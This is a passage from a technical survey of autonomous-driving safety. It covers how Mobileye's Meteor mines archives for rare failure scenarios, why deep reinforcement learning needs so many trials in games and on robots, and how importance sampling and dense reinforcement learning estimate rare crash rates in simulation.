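Mobileye's Meteor automates the whole process, from finding a failure to choosing the clips for retraining. A vision-language model has written a description of about 120 words for every clip in Mobileye's archive and scored it for properties such as visibility and rarity. An AI agent uses this index in five steps, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate with pedestrians:

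1. Failure: the agent examines a training clip that the current network gets wrong, such as a person the network has failed to detect.
2. Hypothesis: it proposes a cause in words, for instance that the network relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together.
3. Search: it writes queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", runs them on the archive and ranks the results.
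4. Test of reproducibility: it runs the network on the retrieved clips. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the hypothesis.
5. Retraining: the clips go into the network's training data, together with generated variations if the archive contains too few.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes another example, where the hypothesis is that the network gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road.

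Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the method scenario boosting. Its objective is their worst-scenario measure of safety, described in the first section, written as a game:

choose the parameters that minimise: maximum over scenarios of (average loss over variations of the scenario)

SGD adjusts the parameters to lower this number, while Meteor searches for the scenario that makes it as large as possible.

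The name comes from boosting, an older method by Freund and Schapire that trains a model, gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong, trains another, and repeats. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe its objective as the maximum loss over individual examples. AdaBoost, the best-known version, minimises an average instead, but the penalty grows exponentially with the size of the mistake, so a few bad examples can still dominate the average.

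They see two flaws in boosting for driving. One wrong label can disrupt training, because no correct model will fit that example. Boosting also uses only the training set, which may contain too few variations of a rare scenario. Averaging the loss within each scenario reduces the effect of wrong labels. If one mislabelled clip has a loss of 5, it sets the maximum over individual clips, but adds only 0.025 to the average of a scenario with 200 clips. Searching the archive provides more variations, which also makes it harder for the network to succeed by memorising a few clips.

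The test of reproducibility does not separate rare scenarios from hard ones. Pedestrians in dense fog will produce a high loss across many clips, even if the network has already learned all it can from the images. Meteor would classify this as a failure, and an objective based on the maximum loss would keep directing training towards it. Jiang and colleagues' result with the detector's worst mistakes suggests that such training could be wasted. Comparing each scenario's loss with the lowest achievable loss would help, but requires estimating that minimum.

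Mobileye has not published failure rates from before and after retraining with Meteor, and there appears to be no independent test of it. The studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Tsujimoto make it plausible that retraining on well-chosen clips helps, although both measured detection of fairly common objects rather than driving. Retraining may not be enough even when the danger is well known, as an effort to correct Waymo's behaviour around school buses in Austin showed.

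### What a search can miss

The maximum in Mobileye's objective covers only the scenarios that Meteor has proposed, so the true worst case is at least as bad and may be much worse. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", but they don't show how much of it Meteor has enumerated.

Few projects that mine recorded data for rare cases measure how many they miss. Reviewers checked the miles that Xu and colleagues' filters selected and rejected most of them as false positives. Nobody reviewed the remaining miles, so the number of challenging scenes that the filters missed is unknown.

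To know which rare cases a search has missed, people have to examine all the data. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent eight months examining 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets and marking every instance of 90 rare categories, including wheelchairs, loose animals and open car bonnets. The team then tested how well existing models could find images containing these categories from a written query.

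The best model had a mean average precision of 14.3%. On a simpler measure it scored 17.9%, which means that if 100 images match a query, about 18 of them appear in the first 100 results. A random 100 images from the test set would include about 0.1, so the search is a very useful filter, but most of the relevant images are further down the list. Searching with example pictures instead of words worked less well, at 8.3%. Further training on the new annotations raised another model's score for written queries from 9.1% to 12.1%.

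The wrong results were often close in meaning to the query. A query for medical staff returned ambulances, one for open bonnets returned cars with other parts open, and one for fog returned views through a dirty windscreen. Embacher and colleagues did not test Meteor, which may do better because it also searches written descriptions, tries several queries and re-ranks the results.

For training, 18 varied examples out of 100 might be enough. But the missed images may be the ones that matter most. If an object is too small or too well hidden for the search model to recognise, the driving network may well overlook it too. Rarity scores and takeovers can catch some cases that nobody thought to describe, so it makes sense to combine them with searches.

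No method can retrieve an event that the archive does not contain. Mobileye says it has millions of hours of recorded driving. At the assumed p, each million hours would include about 180 fallen motorcyclists, enough to learn from. But in the harder of Koopman's two cases, five million hours at 25 miles per hour would contain only about 125 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, almost all of them just once. Mobileye says that Meteor does not target "black swan" events, which it calls essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. That is a sensible use of effort, but the risk from these events remains if there are many such combinations.

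Recorded data also lacks bad outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* points out that when a dangerous situation appears in ordinary driving data, someone almost always resolves it before a crash. The researchers gave two existing video models footage from between half a second and two seconds before real crashes, and the models often generated a future with no collision. Searching the ordinary driving data for near misses would have added more examples that ended safely.

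The researchers therefore added 6,194 crash clips from a separate collection of accident videos. Their new model anticipated collisions more reliably and rarely gave false alarms in routine driving. This approach works only if someone has filmed such crashes. Archives of robot-arm data are far smaller and contain few failures, so engineers who want a robot to learn from an injury or a near miss may have no recording of one.

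## How many trials deep reinforcement learning needs, and why

Reinforcement learning (RL) can provide examples of the mistakes that recordings lack, but it usually needs an enormous number of trials. The best-known systems practised in simulation for the equivalent of decades or millennia. Some physical robots have learned a single task in under three hours, but with help that most of the simulated systems did not have.

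### From DQN to OpenAI Five

Most of the measurements come from video games, where the score provides a ready-made reward. DQN, which the AI company DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play many Atari 2600 games at a human level from the screen's pixels. It used 200 million frames per game, or 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN in one agent. This agent matched DQN's best median score after 32 hours of play per game and passed every earlier method in the comparison within 204 hours.

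Other systems were designed for higher scores and used far more experience. Agent57 was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, as *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) notes. That paper's agent, MEME, beat the benchmark on all 57 games with 390 million frames, according to the technology news site Synced (2022).

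OpenAI trained an agent, OpenAI Five, to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The training ran for months on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues estimate in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that a person would need tens of thousands of years to play as much as OpenAI Five did in training. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

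In the same year, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which moves would solve the cube, so the network only had to learn how to carry them out. With a real cube, the hand solved the hardest scrambles in about a fifth of its attempts.

| System | Experience | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, to match DQN | 7 million frames | 32 hours |
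| DQN | 200 million frames | 926 hours |
| MEME | 390 million frames | 75 days |
| Agent57 | nearly 80 billion frames | 42 years |
| AlphaZero, board games | 21 million games | 11,500 years at five games a day |
| OpenAI's robot hand | simulated manipulation | about 13,000 years |
| OpenAI Five | simulated matches | tens of thousands of years |

The figure for AlphaZero comes from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that a professional player can play at most five games a day.

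### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 111 minutes of play. The professional tester whose results define the human level practised for about as long. Researchers convert points into a score on which random play gets 0 and the tester gets 1:

score = (agent's points − random player's points) / (tester's points − random player's points)

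They then summarise the results across the 26 games using the mean, the median or the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of all the scores.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 | – |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | – |
| Simulus | 2025 | – | – | 0.99 |
| TWISTER | 2025 | 1.62 | 0.77 | – |
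| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.57 | 0.71 | – |
| Controlled-bootstrapping agent | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero was the first agent to exceed the human level on this test. It learns a model of how the game responds to each action and uses it to look several moves ahead. Its mean and median scores were close to DQN's 2.20 and 0.96, though it used one five-hundredth of the data.

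BBF, from Schwarzer and colleagues, reached a similar level without a model of the game and with much less hardware. They also tested it on 55 games that sometimes repeated the previous action at random. Even so, two hours of play were enough for BBF to roughly match DQN. After 18.5 hours, it matched Rainbow's performance after 370 hours.

Progress has been slower since. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports the highest mean and median in the table, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called it the state of the art. The agents in *Simulus* (2025), *DyMoDreamer* (2025) and *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), which introduced TWISTER, did not surpass EfficientZero V2 on any measure they share. The last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and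 Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which also supplies the figures for BBF. Its agent had the highest IQM in the paper's comparison, but that comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2, whose median is higher.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Simulus scored about five times the human level. In Alien, a maze game, it scored 7% of the human level. Even the 2026 agent beat the tester on only 14 of the 26 games.

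The games are also an easier selection than the full Atari set. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, describe them as games that do not require advanced exploration or memory. But the agents start with random parameters, whereas the tester, like a learner driver, already had years of other experience.

### One reward for many actions

A reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it, and the training method has to work out which of them mattered. As Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics*, the policy tries to maximise the discounted return:

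return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. In Atari, 100 actions take about seven seconds. A reward that arrives 100 actions from now counts for 5% of its value if γ is 0.97 and for 74% if γ is 0.997. A low γ makes the learning problem simpler, but consequences more than a few seconds away then have little effect on the policy. BBF gradually raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997.

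Many RL methods improve the policy by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters raises the expected return:

policy gradient = average of (gradient of log probability of the action taken × return that followed)

The computer runs the current policy, notes the return after each action, and makes actions with high returns more probable. The simplest version of this method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Its updates are in the right direction on average but very noisy, because the return also depends on luck and on every other action in the episode.

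Suppose an episode has 1,000 decisions, each a random choice between an option that adds one point to the return and an option that subtracts one. The first decision changes the return by two points, while the other 999 give it a standard deviation of about 32 points, the square root of 999. Comparing the average return after each option for the first decision takes about 1,000 episodes before the noise in the comparison falls to two points, the size of the effect itself. At a minute per episode, that is about 17 hours of practice.

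Subtracting a baseline from each return, usually an estimate of the average return from that situation, removes some of the noise. If every return lies between 990 and 1,010, REINFORCE makes large updates towards whatever actions the policy happened to take. Subtracting a baseline of 1,000 leaves numbers between −10 and 10. The gradient stays correct on average because the action probabilities must add up to one, so pushing them all up equally would change nothing.

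DQN and its successors take another route. They estimate the value of each possible action, and adjust each estimate towards a target that is available one step later:

target = reward + γ × highest estimated value of any action in the next situation

The network can therefore learn from a step without waiting for the episode to end. But the target contains the network's own estimates, and picking the highest one favours those that are too high by accident. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes how this error can grow. When an action earns a reward, the network also raises its estimate for the same action in the next situation, because the two situations look alike. The next target then includes this inflated estimate. In an idealised case, the estimate climbs to the reward divided by (1 − γ), which is 100 times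 the reward if γ is 0.99. The agent in the last row of the table interrupts this loop by calculating the target without the action that has just earned a reward.

Feigenbaum and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the estimates of five BBF networks. They reused each piece of experience less than BBF's designers recommend, to save computing time. Averaging raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96 and beat a single BBF network on 15 of the 26 games, but took about eight times the computation.

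### Finding the first reward

None of these methods can learn from a reward that the policy never receives. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. According to *DyMoDreamer*, a policy that moves at random will almost surely never score within the number of steps the Atari 100k test allows. To avoid this, the researchers made the untrained agent choose its actions much less randomly in this one game, so that it would stop wandering back and forth.

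The chance of reaching a reward by luck falls exponentially with the number of correct actions required in a row. If the first reward requires ten correct choices from four options each, a random policy finds it about once in a million attempts, so the first reward is itself a rare event.

DQN takes the action it rates highest most of the time and a random action otherwise. This is enough to discover that a slightly different move works better, but Hessel and colleagues point out that it seldom uncovers plans that extend far into the future. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must take many actions before the first reward. Designers can help by adding small rewards for progress.

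### Reusing old experience

The policy gradient is an average over the actions of the current policy. Once training changes the policy, earlier trials no longer give the right average, so the simplest methods, called on-policy, discard them. Off-policy methods, including DQN, can keep learning from trials run with older policies. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in experiments on physical robots, standard on-policy methods can require around ten times as many samples as off-policy ones. With careful tuning, the gap shrinks to a factor of two or three on some tasks.

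An off-policy method can still waste data by using it too few times. DQN stores its last million steps but makes only one parameter update for every four actions. BBF makes eight updates for every action, which is 32 times as many. Raising the number of updates per action does not work alone for most agents, because their networks fit the first few minutes of experience too closely and then adapt poorly to anything new.

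BBF avoids this by partly resetting its network after every 40,000 updates, or about five and a half minutes of play. It sets the final layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. BBF keeps the stored experience, so the network can relearn from all of it without the biases from its early training.

Enlarging the network alone does not help either, unlike in Kaplan and colleagues' language models. When Feigenbaum and colleagues enlarged BBF's network from 39 million parameters to about 210 million and changed nothing else, its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72, probably because it overfitted. Five separate networks of about the same total size scored much higher and trained faster.

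The gains on Atari 100k therefore come largely from using more computation for each minute of play. This is worthwhile for a robot, since an hour of computing usually costs far less than an hour of supervised practice.

### Learning to see from a score

An Atari agent starts without knowing which pixels belong together, and it can learn very little about this from the reward. Ye and colleagues found that rewards and the estimates derived from them were too weak a signal for learning an accurate model of the game. EfficientZero therefore also predicts its own internal description of the next screen, then compares the prediction with the description its network computes from the real image. Each comparison involves at least a few hundred numbers, while the reward is a single number and often zero.

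BBF has a similar additional task, and its performance dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed that task. In both agents, much of what the network learns about the screen comes from the screen itself. A network that can already interpret images when training starts could save even more trials, and the robot systems that learn fastest use such networks.

### How much one result can teach

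Information theory puts an upper limit on what a policy can learn from a reward. If an attempt ends in either success or failure, and s is the probability of success, the result carries on average this many bits:

information = −s × log₂(s) − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s)

When an attempt is scored only as a success or failure, the result gives at most one bit of information on average, and this maximum is reached when the two outcomes are equally likely. At a success rate of 99%, the result gives 0.08 bits on average, so it takes at least 12 attempts to get one bit. If a policy fails once in a million episodes, it takes about 47,000 episodes, which is part of the reason RL has such difficulty with rare catastrophes.

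The philosopher Toby Ord applied this limit to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text and then receives the correct one. Ord estimates that each correct token supplies up to 16 bits of information at the start of training and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4's parameters could store about 3 bits for every token of its training data.

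In RL on problems with checkable answers, the model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it receives a pass or a fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that would take a person an hour or longer, Ord guesses that a model may write a million tokens, which lowers the limit to a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, Ord estimates that the change from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

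Ord also lists reasons why the comparison may overstate the problem:

- Both figures are upper limits, and a model may fall well short of either.
- A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, although the model may not be able to use much of the extra detail.
- Some bits are worth more than others. Whether an answer was right nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on the internet hardly matters at all.

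A further reason is that the limit covers only the reward. A robot also observes the effects of its actions, and methods such as EfficientZero learn from those observations even when the reward is zero. Ord's calculation therefore explains why a policy that learns only from final results needs so many attempts, but it does not set a minimum number for RL in general.

The same reasoning shows why demonstrations are so valuable. Suppose a robot arm takes 30 seconds to insert a plug and receives ten commands a second. Practising alone, it gets at most one bit of information from each attempt, whereas a recording of a person demonstrating the task contains a workable command for each of the 300 time steps.

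Ord's best guess is that RL has nevertheless been so successful because it teaches narrow tasks in great depth. DeepMind's early Atari agents fit this description, since training on one game usually made them worse at learning another. Most of the robots that have learned quickly also fit it.

### Fast learning on physical robots

Ibarz and colleagues reviewed their own experiments with real robots and found that tasks such as opening a door or stacking Lego blocks usually took two to four hours of practice. Some tasks using camera images took a few hundred trials, or two to three hours including the time to put everything back in place.

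In one of these, a robot learned to push a block into a shape-sorting cube. It held the cube in its other hand, so the training program always had the hole's exact position and could return the cube to its starting position. Nine simple controllers first learned the task using the hole's position, one for each of nine cube positions. The program then used them to train a single network that received only camera images.

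Learning a model of how the arm and the objects move can save even more time. With such a model, a robot learned to stack Lego blocks in about ten minutes, while a comparable experiment without one took a little over two hours. But Ibarz and colleagues add that these image-based skills worked only with the objects used in training and worked poorly when the camera images changed in realistic ways.

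Learning to walk can take less time than learning to handle objects. In 2022, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine reported that a four-legged robot had learned to walk on real ground in about 20 minutes. The robot sensed its own joints and movement and did not have to interpret images. The reward measured forward speed at every step, so the robot got feedback throughout each attempt instead of only at the end. The researchers also restricted how far its joints could move, which ruled out many useless movements.

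HIL-SERL, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in 2024, learned tasks as delicate as inserting a memory module into a computer's circuit board. It reached near-perfect success rates within one to two and a half hours of practice per task. Its training proceeds as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task a few dozen times at most.
2. The engineers train a small classifier to recognise success in camera images. It supplies the reward.
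3. The robot practises while a person watches, takes over when it is about to go wrong, and then hands back control.
4. An off-policy method learns from the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts together.

Each part removes one of the causes of slow learning. The demonstrations give the robot successful attempts from the start, so it does not have to find the first reward by luck. A correction shows what to do at the moment of the mistake, which a failed attempt alone does not show. The off-policy method reuses all the data. The vision network has already learned from ordinary photographs. Each task is short, so the consequences of an action appear within seconds.

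Many newer systems start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and written instructions into movements and has already been trained on many recordings of robots. *BEE* (2026) leaves such a model unchanged and trains a second policy to adjust its movements. The paper describes unaided exploration on real robots as far too costly, so it also relies on human corrections.

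People correct a robot more precisely in some directions than in others. Someone guiding a plug into a socket, for example, might always choose the same height but approach from slightly different angles. BEE estimates how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. It keeps the policy close to the estimated corrections in directions where they are consistent and lets it search for something better where they vary. Over three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time, while two other methods with the same amount of practice succeeded 57.5% and 42.1% of the time.

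Corrections can also be wrong. A humanoid robot has so many joints that the person steering it often hesitates or makes mistakes, and a policy that copied every correction would copy these too. *ROVE* (2026) therefore learns to estimate how useful each stretch of experience was, whether it came from the person or the robot, and uses these estimates to improve the policy. *Q-OIL* (2026) also learns from interventions while encouraging the robot to explore beyond them. Its experiments on a real arm covered three tasks and had only one human supervisor. Its simulated experiments with human supervisors used less varied starting positions to shorten training.

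The hours of practice in these studies don't include the recordings and photographs used to train the starting networks. The practice also teaches only a narrow skill, so a robot that has learned to insert one kind of memory module would need more training for a different connector.

With a 91.2% success rate, BEE still fails about once in 11 attempts. Even 100 successes in a row would show only that a robot's failure rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of three.

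### Simulated and physical trials

The number of trials matters much less in simulation. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) cites a simulator that could produce a billion frames for $25. At 60 frames a second, that is 193 days of experience for about half a cent an hour. Paying a person $20 an hour to supervise a physical robot for the same time would cost about $93,000 in wages alone.

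Simulators have since become much faster. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) introduces one for the strategy game Generals.io that produces more than 40 million frames a second on a single GPU. It could generate 80 billion frames, as many as Agent57 used, in about 33 minutes, although a frame of Generals.io is not equivalent to a frame of Atari. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the paper's agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. When an agent will only ever play the game, there is little reason to limit the number of trials.

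Physical robots cannot speed up in this way. A thousand robot hands practising day and night would have needed about 13 years to collect the experience that OpenAI's hand gained in simulation. They would also have worn out, and people would constantly have had to pick up dropped cubes.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* concludes that better results in games do not necessarily lead to better results in the real world. Real-world progress requires either better sample efficiency, so that robots can learn from real trials, or simulators accurate enough for policies to transfer. Simulated images and forces differ from real ones, a problem Tai and colleagues call the reality gap, and a policy may depend on details that differ. Driving companies that train policies by self-play on a very large scale accept this risk because simulated trials cost less than real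 ones.

Sample efficiency alone would not make real trials acceptable in the most dangerous situations. The robots that learned within hours could make mistakes without hurting anyone, such as when a small walking robot fell over or an arm missed a socket. Even if a car needed only ten trials to learn about fallen motorcyclists, those trials would have to take place somewhere other than a road.

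## Rare failures in reinforcement learning and how to sample them

A simulated car can hit a fallen motorcyclist without hurting anyone, but if the simulated traffic is realistic, the motorcyclist appears no more often than on a real road. A policy trained with RL then gets its most important reward about once in a million episodes.

### When the decisive reward is a rare disaster

Suppose each episode is a 20-second drive, and hitting a fallen motorcyclist costs a million points. A reckless policy hits every fallen motorcyclist it meets, while a cautious policy hits none but loses 0.1 points per episode by slowing down for harmless objects. In the long run, the reckless policy loses an average of one point per episode, ten times as much as the cautious one. Over 100,000 episodes, however, there is a 90% chance that it never meets a fallen motorcyclist and scores better than the cautious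 policy. If it hits one, its average loss over those episodes is ten points, ten times its long-run average. RL learns from comparisons like this, so it would usually make the policy more reckless and very occasionally make it much more cautious.

To find how many episodes an accurate estimate needs, count each episode as 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't:

1. A single result has mean p and variance p(1 − p).
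2. The average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. Dividing by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(np)).

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula for simulated driving tests. For a relative error of 10%, n has to be about 100/p, which for the reckless policy is 100 million episodes, with about 100 collisions. The 10% is one standard deviation, so the 95% margin is about 20%, which agrees with the 96 deaths in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

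A fast simulator can run 100 million episodes. The one that O'Kelly and colleagues built runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so 1,000 processors would need about 19 hours. But if training works and the policy now hits only one fallen motorcyclist in 1,000, its failure probability is one in a billion, and the same measurement takes two years. The better a system is at its task, the harder it is to estimate how often it fails, which Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) call a major challenge in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*.

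Further training also becomes harder as failures become rarer. DQN stores a million steps, which at ten decisions a second cover only 5,000 of these episodes. Once the failure rate is well below one in 5,000, the stored experience usually contains no failures. Later updates can then undo the behaviour that prevented failures, because no stored example penalises the change.

### Perfect in training, dangerous in new surroundings

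Engineers can make a danger as common as they like in a simulator, but the policy may still not avoid it in new environments. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained DQN agents to reach a goal in simple grid mazes without stepping into lava. Even agents with near-optimal results on 1,000 training mazes did not reliably avoid the lava in new mazes from the same distribution.

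Two changes helped in the mazes. The first was to train nine networks and choose the action with the highest average value, so that one network's overestimate of the value of stepping into lava seldom determined the choice. The second was a "blocker", a classifier that prevented any action it rated more than 50% likely to be catastrophic. According to OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the study, neither change eliminated catastrophes, but both reduced them even after training on few mazes, and neither lowered the share of mazes solved.

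Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player jumps over lava. The researchers tested it with groups of five agents trained on between 10 and 200 levels. A jump lasts about five steps, and the player cannot change course in mid-air. OATML suspects that averaging made successive actions inconsistent, which matters more when a danger unfolds over several steps.

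Disagreement among the five agents still improved predictions of an imminent catastrophe in 1,000 new levels, most clearly for agents trained on only 10 levels and for catastrophes one step away. It helped less when the catastrophe was ten steps away. This limits its value as a signal to call for human help, since a warning one step before landing comes too late to change the jump.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a system that tries to warn of danger earlier. SAGE uses several learned models to predict the next few moments of a drive, and adds the predicted risk of a violation to a measure of the models' uncertainty. If the sum exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the policy later learns from the expert's actions. The expert keeps control for a short stretch, which avoids the inconsistency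 that OATML suspected in CoinRun.

Hu and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenarios based on Waymo recordings and tested them on 100 others. In the hardest version, the surrounding traffic behaved more dangerously than in the recordings:

| Method | Collisions in training scenarios | Collisions in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard RL method | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL, which learns to predict danger | 24.7% | 29.0% |
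| SAGE | 9.1% | 13.2% |

SAGE made driving much safer overall, but it hardly changed the gap between familiar and new scenarios. All three methods collided four or five percentage points more often in the new ones.

Unlike SAC, SAGE also had help from an expert, which was another policy that had already finished training. This advantage also makes a second experiment harder to interpret. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers switched the cars to a new route. The success rate of ordinary RL dropped sharply, while SAGE's dropped less and recovered faster, but SAGE's expert had already learned the new route.

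### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event common in the simulator and then corrects the results. Each episode gets a weight:

weight = probability of the episode in natural traffic / probability of the episode in the simulator

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed episodes divided by the number of all episodes.

Suppose a fallen motorcyclist appears in one in a million episodes and a policy hits one in ten of them, so its true failure rate is one in ten million episodes. Engineers program the simulator to put a fallen motorcyclist in half of all episodes. Each of those episodes has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths. In 2,000 episodes, the policy meets about 1,000 motorcyclists and hits about 100. The estimate is 100 × 0.000002 / 2,000, which is one in ten million, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need a billion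 episodes to reach the same relative error.

The estimate depends on the assumed p. If fallen motorcyclists are really twice as common, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. The method speeds up the search only for the dangers that the engineers made more common. An episode without a fallen motorcyclist has a weight of about 2. If the policy also failed in one ordinary episode in ten million, a sample of 2,000 episodes would almost certainly not include such a failure. If it did include one, the estimate would rise to about 5,000 times the true rate.

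Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) brought these weights into RL in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. Their method estimates the expected return of a fixed policy when a rare event, such as a gust of wind that tips over a robot, can occur at any step. The engineers must know the event's natural probability and be able to change it in the simulator. The method adjusts the simulated probability to match the share of the expected return that comes from rare events, and weights each update to correct the bias this introduces.

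In one test, the rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step. The researchers gave ordinary learning 2,300 steps for every step of their method, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event at least once, but their method was still more accurate. In another test, a program managed a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. The method raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days, and its estimates settled quickly while those of ordinary learning kept fluctuating.

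Frank and colleagues assume that the agent's actions do not affect whether the rare event happens. That is reasonable when a motorcyclist is already lying in the road, but not when the car helps cause a crash by changing lanes. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights to learn a policy for moving computing jobs between servers that occasionally fail, instead of evaluating a fixed policy.

Unlike the class weights described earlier, these corrections do not change the training objective. The policy trains on rare events often, but on average each kind of event influences it as much as it would at its natural frequency.

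### When the weights explode

In the motorcyclist example, the simulator changes one thing per episode. But dangerous traffic usually involves many decisions by many drivers, and an episode's weight is the product of the weights of all those decisions.

Suppose another driver chooses between two equally likely manoeuvres at each step, and the simulator picks the more dangerous one 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies the episode's weight by 0.5/0.6 (about 0.83) if the more dangerous manoeuvre is picked, or by 0.5/0.4 (1.25) if it isn't. After ten steps, 10,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 6,600. After 200 steps, or 20 seconds of driving, it is about three, because the small changes at each step compound until most episodes have weights close to zero and a handful have enormous ones.

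A perfect sampler would avoid this by producing only failures, each kind in proportion to how often it happens in natural traffic. Every weight would then equal p, so one episode would give the exact answer. But engineers would already have to know p to calculate the weights.

O'Kelly and colleagues approximate the perfect sampler with the cross-entropy method:

1. Simulate several thousand episodes and record how close the car came to a collision in each, measured in seconds.
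2. Select the most dangerous few, for example 1%.
3. Shift the sampling towards the starting positions, speeds and driving styles in those episodes.
4. Repeat, then estimate the failure rate from a fresh set of weighted episodes.

They tested two driving policies among five other vehicles on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. In the traffic their sampler generated, other vehicles boxed the car in and approached it faster from behind. The sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, with the greatest advantage for the rarest events. Because about 500 variables described each episode, they had to keep the sampler close to natural traffic to stop the weights from becoming unstable.

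If engineers use the sampler only once, learning it can take more episodes than it saves. For an event with a probability of about one in 100,000, the weighted estimate from 100,000 episodes was as precise as plain sampling with about 250,000, but learning the sampler had taken 500,000 episodes.

Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. A car that collides must first come within ten metres of the other vehicle, then within five, and so on. If there are six stages and each has a probability of one in ten given the one before, the collision has a probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 independent episodes per stage, or 32,400 in all. Plain simulation would need 100 million for the same error. Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling uses a smoother version of this idea.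 It also calculates which changes to an episode would make it more dangerous, rather than finding them by chance.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, note that adaptive importance sampling scales poorly to long episodes. Their samplers therefore choose what to do at each step based on the current state, and the training resembles RL. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, similarly train the environment as an opponent, and report that this takes orders of magnitude fewer samples than the methods they compared it with.

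### Dense reinforcement learning

Training an opponent with RL runs into the same rare-event problem, because the opponent gets a reward only when the car crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., 2023) gets around this by discarding the moments when the opponent's actions would make no difference.

They call a state uncritical if every available action leads to the same expected return, and critical otherwise. In practice, they estimate from above the chance of a crash within about a second and treat the state as uncritical if that chance is negligible. Training then works on an edited version of each episode:

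1. If an episode has no critical states, the program drops it entirely.
2. In the other episodes, it removes the uncritical states.
3. It connects each critical state directly to the next one, as if no time had passed between them.
4. It passes the final reward back along this shortened chain and updates the policy only at the critical states.

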